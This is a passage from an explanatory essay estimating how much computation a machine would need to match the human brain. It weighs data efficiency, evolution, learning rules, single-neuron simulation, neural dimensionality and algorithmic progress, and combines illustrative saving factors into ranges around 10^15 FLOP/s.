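*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) found a top English BLiMP score of 80.75% on the new leaderboard on 6 May 2026. On a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing scores 50%, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top score of 59.54% among models trained on 100 million words. Edman and Fraser's multilingual entry, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), beat its baseline by 11 points and ranked first when they submitted it. But part of the gain came from text that a large language model had summarised and translated, so the small model benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

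Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. Models given as many words as people therefore close most of the gap in common grammar. The gap in comprehension and knowledge is much larger, but children don't learn about the world from words alone.

### What children get besides words

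Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that children receive more data than language models because children can see. If each of the roughly one million fibres leaving an eye carries 10 bits per second and a child is awake for 12 hours a day, both eyes together send the brain about 1.6 × 10^15 bits by the age of five. Llama 3.1's training text, at six characters per word and 8 bits per character, comes to about 3.6 × 10^14 bits, less than a quarter as much.

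Much of the visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, but some of it gives words their meaning. Zador and colleagues point out that a child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy". A language model learns the word only from the other words that appear near it.

So far, pictures have not made small language models better at language. BabyLM has a category in which half of the 100 million training words are captions paired with images. The two baseline models in that category averaged 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tasks, about the same as a GPT-2 trained only on text. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied, which teams couldn't adapt, limited the models' performance. Children who are born blind also learn to talk at about the usual age, so vision can't be essential for grammar and matters more for what children know than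 for how they learn to speak.

Bazin and colleagues found that training language models on the kind of speech children hear had no consistent effect, although such speech seems to matter to English-learning children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same score on BLiMP, a test of basic grammar, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The researchers infer that models and children learn in different ways. They may be right, but the test could also be too easy to reveal a difference between the two kinds of training text.

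The brain's size may explain some of the gap, because larger networks tend to learn more from each example. The larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters, while a brain has at least 10^14 synapses. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a network with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need more than 100 million years to hear that many. On this view, people learn quickly because their brains are very large relative to the data they receive in a lifetime.

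Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford found evidence for this in 2025. With 200 million tokens of text, they used larger networks, stronger safeguards against overfitting and the pooled predictions of several networks, and estimated that this did as well as the standard method would with about five times the data. They could then train a network an eighth of the size to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit of pooling. A child can't move what it has learned into a smaller brain in this way. If brains also use extra connections to learn from little data, a machine with plenty of data could do without many of those connections and the operations they perform.

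### A few examples, and no end to training

People can also pick up a new concept from a single example. In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues showed people one unfamiliar written character and asked them to find another copy of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and a standard deep network 13.5%. But a program that described each character as a series of pen strokes was wrong 3.3% of the time. Building in the right assumptions about how people write was enough for a program to match human learning on this task.

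Large language models can learn from a few examples in their instructions without any change to their weights, but they need a lot of training to acquire this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits it requires develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and BabyLM models are trained on too little text to learn reliably this way. A child would need 125 years to hear 2.5 billion tokens.

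AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than a person could play, but comparing it with experts can make people look like more efficient learners than they are. Most people who play thousands of games don't become top players, so the comparison picks out people with rare talent. A program that reaches their level in nearly every training run doesn't depend on that kind of selection.

Continual learning is harder for machines. When a network trains only on new material, it changes weights that its old skills rely on, and can quickly lose those skills. Zador and colleagues give the example of a program that reads medical scans well at one hospital, does worse at another with different scanners and patients, and can't correct itself. Engineers can protect old skills by mixing old examples with new ones, but using nine old examples for each new one takes ten times as many operations as training on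 the new ones alone. Brains seem to do something similar when they replay recent experiences during sleep, but nobody knows how they protect so much old knowledge with so little repetition.

These advantages mainly reduce the operations needed for learning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, by age 20 it has done about an 800th of the computation used to train Grok 4, so a machine that learned as well as a person could be trained with far less computation.

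### Evolution as a search

Evolution may have found better methods than engineers because it searched for so long. Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems have done since they first appeared. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny, and that the average one had the computing power of a small worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Over roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, that comes to a few times 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's central estimate is about 10^41 FLOP, some 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

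Engineers probably wouldn't need to repeat most of evolution's computation. Mutations aren't directed toward improvements, and each trial yields little more than the number of offspring an animal leaves, which also depends on its immune system, its legs and its luck. Most of the computation in Cotra's total took place in worms and other small animals that were never under much selection pressure for intelligence. An engineer can select for intelligence directly and reject a bad design after a short test rather than a whole lifetime.

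The figure also omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. Evolution took place in the physical world, but engineers who evolved digital animals would have to simulate the world around them. Simulating a detailed world could take more computation than simulating the nervous systems in it. Engineers may be able to train on recorded data or simple simulations instead, as they do now.

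People have used evolution's success as evidence that intelligence can't be too hard to produce, since even a blind search managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a serious objection to this argument. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Anyone who asks the question will still live on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was, so our existence can't show that a search of 10^41 FLOP is usually enough. If we count the failed searches on other planets, each success would take 10^53 FLOP on average.

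The strength of this argument depends partly on how you should reason from your own existence, which philosophers dispute. Some think you should favour theories that imply more observers. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, there are 100 billion times as many inhabited planets as if it evolves on one in a trillion, so on this view your existence strongly favours the first theory. Others reject this step because it also lets you conclude, without gathering any evidence, that the universe is probably full of observers.

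Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence in the history of life. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately from our ancestors, and we could have existed even if they hadn't. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses had at most a very simple nervous system. So the evolution of fairly complex learning from simple nervous systems probably wasn't extremely unlikely. But the earlier steps that all these animals share could have been extremely unlikely, and so could the last step to human reasoning.

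The timing of evolution is another clue to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If this required several very unlikely steps before the planet became uninhabitable, the steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time on planets where they all happened. Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests gaps of roughly that length. That would leave room for only about one such step in the 600 million years or so since early animals with nervous systems appeared. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a probabilistic version of the argument from evolution largely holds.

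None of this shows how good the selected design is, because evolution could only modify brains that already worked and pass on what fits in a genome.

### Local signals and exact errors

When a brain or a network makes a mistake, it has to work out which connections to change. Take a chain of two connections with strengths w₁ and w₂. An input x produces the output y = w₂w₁x. If the correct output is t, we can measure the error as E = (y − t)²/2. The effect on the error of a small change in the first connection is

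dE/dw₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x.

The adjustment to the first connection depends on x, which arrives at that connection, and on the final error and the strength of the second connection, which are elsewhere. Backpropagation, the method behind nearly all modern AI, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the network, multiplying by each connection's strength on the way. A computer can do this because it can look up the strength of any connection. One backward pass gives the right adjustment for every connection.

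A synapse has access to much less information. It can respond to the activity of the two cells it connects, the voltage nearby, and chemicals such as dopamine that reach many synapses at once. Axons carry spikes in one direction, so sending exact errors back would take a second set of connections whose strengths match the first. The brain would also need a way to keep them matched as it learned.

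A shared signal such as dopamine can still guide learning. Each synapse can vary at random and keep the variations that precede a good outcome. But all the synapses vary at once, so the effect of any one is hard to detect among the effects of the rest, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses. A brain with 10^14 synapses can't learn mainly this way in a lifetime.

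The brain may approximate backpropagation instead. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn simple tasks when errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and related methods on a large collection of photographs, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation.

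Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He noted that GPT-4 stores far more facts than any person does, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. If he is right, a machine could store the brain's skills in a smaller network, which would take fewer operations to run.

The brain's learning rule might also suit animals better than backpropagation. Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water, backpropagation weakens the connections from the sight of the river that both expectations share, so the bear also expects less smell. In the proposed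 method, other connections compensate and the bear still expects to smell salmon. In simulations, this method learned faster than backpropagation when data was scarce or tasks kept changing.

These networks were small, and nobody has shown that the cortex learns this way. Settling also takes many rounds of calculation on a digital computer, though currents in a brain could do it physically. So even a better learning rule could need more operations per example on a machine.

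### What it takes to imitate one neuron

Perhaps the brain's advantage lies in its individual neurons. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random spikes into a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. They needed a network with 7 layers of 128 units each to match the cell well. When they removed a type of channel whose current depends on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Scaling up the 7-layer network to the whole brain gives the figure of 10^21 FLOP/s.

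But imitating a device can take far more work than doing its job. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares multiplying two numbers on a laptop with using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them. He also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console with a 3-megahertz processor. A program written to imitate the console perfectly needed a processor of about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the original speed, while programs that were good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz computers.

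Beniaguev and colleagues required closer to perfect accuracy. Their network had to reproduce the cell's response to random inputs, including any details an animal would never use. A smaller network can do the same. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed a model with slowly fading internal memories, like those of a real cell, that matched the same data with fewer than 10,000 parameters instead of about ten million. If each parameter takes one operation per millisecond, that lowers the estimate for the whole brain from 10^21 to 10^18 FLOP/s, although the neuron being imitated is the same.

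Neurons may still do more than add up their inputs. The experiment supports counting some extra operations for dendrites, but it can't show how many of them affect an animal's behavior.

### Could a brain-like algorithm run on a gaming computer?

Byrnes thinks evolution's methods are good but that people can find them. He expects the brain's learning algorithm to contain some fine-tuned detail, though no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. He gives a 75% chance that, once people have found the algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient, a single RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed. The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card that does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

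He starts from Carlsmith's count of spike arrivals but prefers the lower end of the range, 10^14 synapses and firing rates near 0.1 per second. He allows one operation per arrival, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He then suggests that implementing the algorithm directly, instead of simulating neurons, could save another factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he offers no justification for that number. Beyond this, he doesn't expect large savings from better designs. When people propose a cleverer way to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it or does something better.

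Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of knowledge, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, although Byrnes says the change hardly affects his conclusion.

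Cannell objects that the card reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers that it can reuse many times. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense version of the cortex would consist mostly of zeros and, he estimates, need about 10^17 FLOP/s. A machine that processes one input at a time also uses each weight only once before fetching the next. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second need 10^14 bytes per second, a hundred times what the card can deliver. He argues that storing the knowledge in compressed form wouldn't help, because compact networks need more operations to use the knowledge they store.

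Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is compact but seems to think with fewer operations than the brain. He estimates that one pass through it, including a learning step, takes 3 × 10^11 operations. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it does ten times as many in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. This comparison is weak evidence, because it treats one token as a thought and GPT-3 was much less capable than von Neumann. Cannell's point about memory is sound for one machine running alone. A data centre can avoid much of the problem by running many copies with the same weights, as it does for chatbots, but not if each copy keeps learning and their weights diverge.

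Byrnes himself names an even more basic risk. Researchers may miss a principle that isn't strictly necessary for intelligence but saves many orders of magnitude of computation, and compensate by using larger machines. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after a machine first matched people, doing so would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times the speed of the card. Byrnes suspects that many of the forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms.

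### Algorithmic progress

Machine methods are still getting much better, which suggests they are not close to the best possible. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues found that the number of parameters needed for a given test score halved about every three and a half months between 2023 and 2025. Running a model with fewer parameters takes fewer operations per token. The number of parameters needed for a given level of real ability probably fell more slowly, because test questions leak into training data and small models often learn from the outputs of large ones.

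Engineers have become much better at using large amounts of computation and data, but only somewhat better at making machines learn from small amounts. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual inventions behind these gains on small models. Together with others from the literature, these inventions reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100, while the trend since 2012 implied a factor of about 22,000. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models gained much less, which fits BabyLM's slow progress.

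So machine methods recently had a lot of room for improvement, and probably still have some. That makes it less likely that engineers will be stuck with algorithms much worse than the brain's, but fast improvement doesn't show how good the algorithms will eventually get. The brain's clearest advantage is in learning, which mostly affects how much computation training takes. Once trained, a machine could plausibly need ten times as many operations as the brain if evolution's algorithms are better, or a tenth as many if the machine's are better.

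## Combining the constraints into an estimate

One can combine the constraints by starting from an estimate of the brain's computing power and dividing it by the saving factor for each constraint:

new estimate = 10^15 / (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …).

The starting figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. A factor can also be below 1, which raises the estimate. For example, if a machine's algorithms need ten times as many operations as the brain's, the factor for algorithms is 0.1.

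### A low and a high factor for each constraint

The factors below are illustrations, not measurements. Nobody has lifted one of these constraints from a brain and counted the operations that remained.

| Constraint | Low | High | What the high factor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce energy | 1 | 1.5 | Fewer, busier neurons could convey the same information |
| Noisy parts | 1 | 10 | Most synapses between the same two neurons are interchangeable, and some whole neurons are copies |
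| Slow signals and limited wiring | 1 | 2 | Half of all operations relay messages, repeat work done elsewhere or make up for slow parts |
| Small genome | 1 | 3 | Two thirds of an adult's connections are left over from a generic plan |
| Growth and ancestry | 1 | 1.5 | A third of all operations take place in tissue that grew only because other parts did |
| Recent skills | 1 | 2 | Half of all operations serve skills like abstract reasoning, which a machine can do with almost none |
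| Algorithms | 0.1 | 10 | Engineers find methods ten times better than evolution's |

There are also good reasons for the low factors. Scarce energy and limited wiring made the brain do less, but the starting figure already reflects these limits because it counts only the brain's actual spikes and synapses. Neurons that look like copies may carry different information, and learning may have put the generic connections to use. The table has no row for the gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limits because closing it would change only the energy each operation uses.

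### If the constraints mostly caused waste

If the constraints mostly made the brain wasteful, the estimate should be lower. Multiplying all the high factors gives 2,700, which would lower it to about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but this counts some of the reductions twice.

A saving factor of s removes a share 1 − 1/s of the operations, so a factor of 1.5 removes a third. If two constraints each account for a third of the operations, the combined factor depends on how much those operations overlap. It is 1.5 if they are the same operations, and 3 if they don't overlap, because only a third of the operations then remain. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.25, which is correct only if the second constraint accounts for a third of the operations left after lifting the first.

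Several factors in the table probably overlap. The energy factor comes from merging groups of neurons, and the noise factor may come from merging the same groups. Many of the surplus connections that the genome factor removes could be duplicates that the noise factor has already removed. A machine saves operations on recent skills by using better algorithms, which have their own row. Setting the factors for energy, the genome and recent skills to 1 leaves 10 × 2 × 1.5 × 10 = 300, so the estimate becomes

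10^15 / 300 ≈ 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

That is about a thirtieth of what a V100 can do. It is below Carlsmith's main range, although he finds it plausible that less than 10^13 is enough. But even before counting better algorithms, you would have to believe that the brain, which uses a fifth of the body's energy, wastes 29 of every 30 operations.

### If the constraints mostly enforced thrift

Now suppose you think the constraints forced evolution to find economical methods. The first six factors are then 1. If engineers' methods are also ten times worse than evolution's, the estimate becomes

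10^15 / 0.1 = 10^16 FLOP/s,

or about a hundred V100s.

Adding another factor of 0.1 because cells use physical processes that take a lot of computation to simulate would usually be double counting too. A machine has to simulate cells only if it copies evolution's methods instead of using engineers' methods. To get 10^17 FLOP/s this way, you would have to argue that a machine needs both computationally intensive simulation and algorithms inferior to evolution's.

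### Ten dimensions in thousands of neurons

The saving from merging neurons could be much larger than the table allows. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar suggesting that activity in a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. He says he would investigate this first.

The firing rates of n neurons at one moment define a point in a space with n dimensions. If the rates of two neurons always rise and fall together, their points lie on a line, and one number describes both. Neuroscientists call such a low-dimensional structure within a much larger space a neural manifold.

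If ten numbers captured everything a network of 5,000 neurons does, a machine could match the network with far less computation. Updating the numbers 100 times a second, with each depending on all ten, would take roughly 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 operations per second. By Lennie's figures, about 14 million spikes arrive in the same network each second, which is 1,400 times the number of operations.

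But ten dimensions may not capture everything. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, count dimensions with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. If activity varies equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, it is only 1.2. Those hundred weak directions could still carry signals that the animal needs.

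Short recordings also make brain activity look simpler than it is. Activity in the cortex often takes about 100 milliseconds to change substantially, and reaching for an object takes about a second, so one reach provides only about ten independent snapshots. Ten snapshots can't reveal more than ten dimensions, however many the network uses. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a randomly connected network would show over such a short time, and their result matched recordings from the motor cortex of primates. Finding few dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the brain's wiring is organised around a few variables. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) also warns that methods for projecting data onto fewer dimensions don't reveal a manifold directly, and researchers infer it from the activity.

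The number of dimensions also rises as researchers record more neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 for the worm *C. elegans*, hundreds for zebrafish and, by extrapolation, about 10,000 to a million for mice. According to the paper, the animals' limited behaviour and the length of the recordings lower these numbers.

Having fewer variables doesn't guarantee fewer operations, because each variable may depend on all the others. Suppose a mouse brain has 70 million neurons, each with 7,000 synapses and firing once a second. About 5 × 10^11 spikes then arrive at synapses every second. With d variables that all affect each other, 100 updates a second take about 100d² operations. That is about 1/50 of the number of spike arrivals if d is 10,000, but about 200 times that number if d is a million.

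### Counting transistors and removing brain parts

Carlsmith also applies his method to a V100 chip, as if nobody understood how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual rate of about 10^14. A digital circuit can need more than 20,000 transistors to multiply two 32-bit numbers, and much of a chip stores data or moves it around. If synapses are like transistors, counting spike arrivals could overstate the brain's useful operations just as badly.

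But a synapse might be more like a whole multiplier, and a neuron more like a small processor. Counting at too high a level gives an underestimate. If you thought a V100 was a single part that did one operation per tick, you would get 10^9 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times too low.

Neuroscientists' usual methods may not reveal which level to count. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried these methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. So the comparison with transistors is a good reason to be less certain about the starting figure, but it doesn't justify dividing it by 200,000.

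Some people manage well without large parts of the brain. A very small number have no cerebellum, which normally contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total. According to some reports, their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all, though other researchers dispute this, and the condition can also impair movement. Most of the cerebellum's neurons have few synapses, and it makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. If about 10% of spike arrivals take place there, leaving it out reduces the estimate of computing power by a factor of only 1.1, not the factor of five that its share of neurons would suggest.

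Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe seizures. In a 2004 study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 such patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients compared. Their brains weren't healthy before the operation, so this doesn't show that a healthy brain could do without one hemisphere. Even if it did, that would only halve the estimate. Carlsmith also wants an estimate for everything people can do, including neurosurgery and calligraphy, and he expects that some tasks need most of the brain.

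### What cells do cheaply

Some processes take few resources in a cell but a lot of computation to simulate. An analog circuit can multiply two currents with 4 to 8 transistors, compared with about 3,000 in a digital 8-bit multiplier. A cell's membrane also responds to its inputs continuously, while a computer has to recalculate the response at every time step.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second. On average, one spike arrives every millisecond, so at one operation per spike, a computer needs one operation per millisecond to simulate the neuron. Now suppose the neuron's dendrites have 100 sections, and each section transforms its combined input in a way that takes ten operations to calculate. Updating every section each millisecond adds 1,000 operations per millisecond, which makes the total about a thousand times higher. Carlsmith notes that many models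 of dendrites use fewer sections, and that a computer may not have to update them every millisecond.

Electrical synapses raise a similar problem because current can flow through them at any time. A computer may have to update each one every millisecond, while a chemical synapse that receives one spike a second needs only one update a second. Even if only one synapse in a thousand were electrical, those synapses would need about as many operations as all the others together.

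Some neurons are also extremely precise. Cells in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If simulating the whole brain required steps of 10 microseconds, updating every synapse at every step would take 100 times as many operations as it would with steps of a millisecond. Such precision may be rare, though, or it may come from combining many less precise inputs.

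Other omissions matter less. There are about as many glia as neurons, and some glia also send signals. If a glial cell needed as many operations as a neuron on average, including glia would only about double the estimate.

The estimate could be too low in many ways, but Carlsmith points out that some of them are linked. If synapses do complex calculations that nobody can simplify, dendrites probably do too. Such links lower the chance that at least one of the possibilities is real. With five independent possibilities at 10% each, that chance would be 41%, but if all five depended on the same unknown fact about neurons, it would be only about 10%.

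### Common errors

Redundancy and low-dimensional activity can reflect the same saving, so multiplying their factors can count it twice. Suppose 1,000 neurons hold ten values, with 100 copies of each. Removing the extra copies leaves ten neurons, a saving factor of 100. Recordings from the original 1,000 neurons would show ten dimensions, which also suggests a factor of 100. Multiplying the two factors gives 10,000, which would leave only a tenth of a neuron to hold all ten values.

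People also mistake energy savings for savings in operations. Ten V100s can do 10^15 FLOP/s on about 3,000 watts. Chips that used a tenth as much energy per operation would reduce the power to 300 watts, but the machine would still have to do 10^15 FLOP/s.

Another error is to confuse the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run it. Training a language model with 100 billion parameters on 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. A method that learned equally well from a thousandth of the text would reduce this to 6 × 10^21, but the model would still need 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token.

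A machine that keeps learning while it works needs more computing power than one that doesn't. In one model of learning, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. By Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate, this model takes 2 to 30 times as many operations as one with a single number per synapse.

Finally, a method that needs fewer operations can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about a million single-digit multiplications. People had been doing arithmetic for thousands of years before the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba discovered a method in 1960 that takes only 59,049. If you think there is a 30% chance that engineers will soon find an algorithm that needs a tenth of the brain's operations, your median estimate for a machine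 built then should stay at 10^15 FLOP/s, because lowering it to 10^14 would treat the discovery as certain.

Carlsmith distinguishes the least computing power that could ever be enough from the amount the first successful machine will use. Superintelligent aliens might reach the minimum, but that wouldn't tell us when people could. People who think the brain is wasteful and people who think it is efficient may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. For example, 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s could be enough in principle even if the first successful machine uses 10^16.

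### Which factors matter most

The estimates in the two worked cases differ by a factor of about 3,000. Algorithms account for a factor of 100, noise for 10, and wiring and growth together for 3. Energy has a factor of 1 in both cases.

The adjustments for redundancy and for algorithms can also cancel each other out. If nine tenths of the brain's operations are redundant but machines use algorithms ten times less efficient than the brain's, the estimate stays at 10^15 FLOP/s. Someone who thinks the brain has no redundancy and machines will have equally efficient algorithms gets the same number, so people can agree on the total and still disagree about the brain.

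In a middle case, noise accounts for a factor of 3, and wiring, the genome and growth together account for a factor of 1.5. The estimate then falls to about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s if machines' algorithms are as good as the brain's, 2 × 10^13 if they are ten times better, and 2 × 10^15 if they are ten times worse.

The starting figure is even less certain than the factor for algorithms. Carlsmith's main range extends a factor of 100 in each direction from 10^15, or two powers of ten, while the factor for algorithms adds one power of ten in each direction. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is roughly

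√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2

powers of ten, or a factor of about 170 in each direction. Knowing exactly how good machines' algorithms will be would reduce that only to 100. The errors may not be independent, however. If neurons do simpler calculations than most models assume, the starting figure is too high, and engineers may also find it easier to match the brain's methods. If both errors went fully in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of 1,000.

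Better measurements of the brain could therefore narrow the estimate as much as settling some of the arguments about constraints. Measuring the average firing rate accurately would narrow Carlsmith's range for spike arrivals by a factor of ten, and learning whether the factor for noise is 1 or 10 would narrow the estimate by the same amount.
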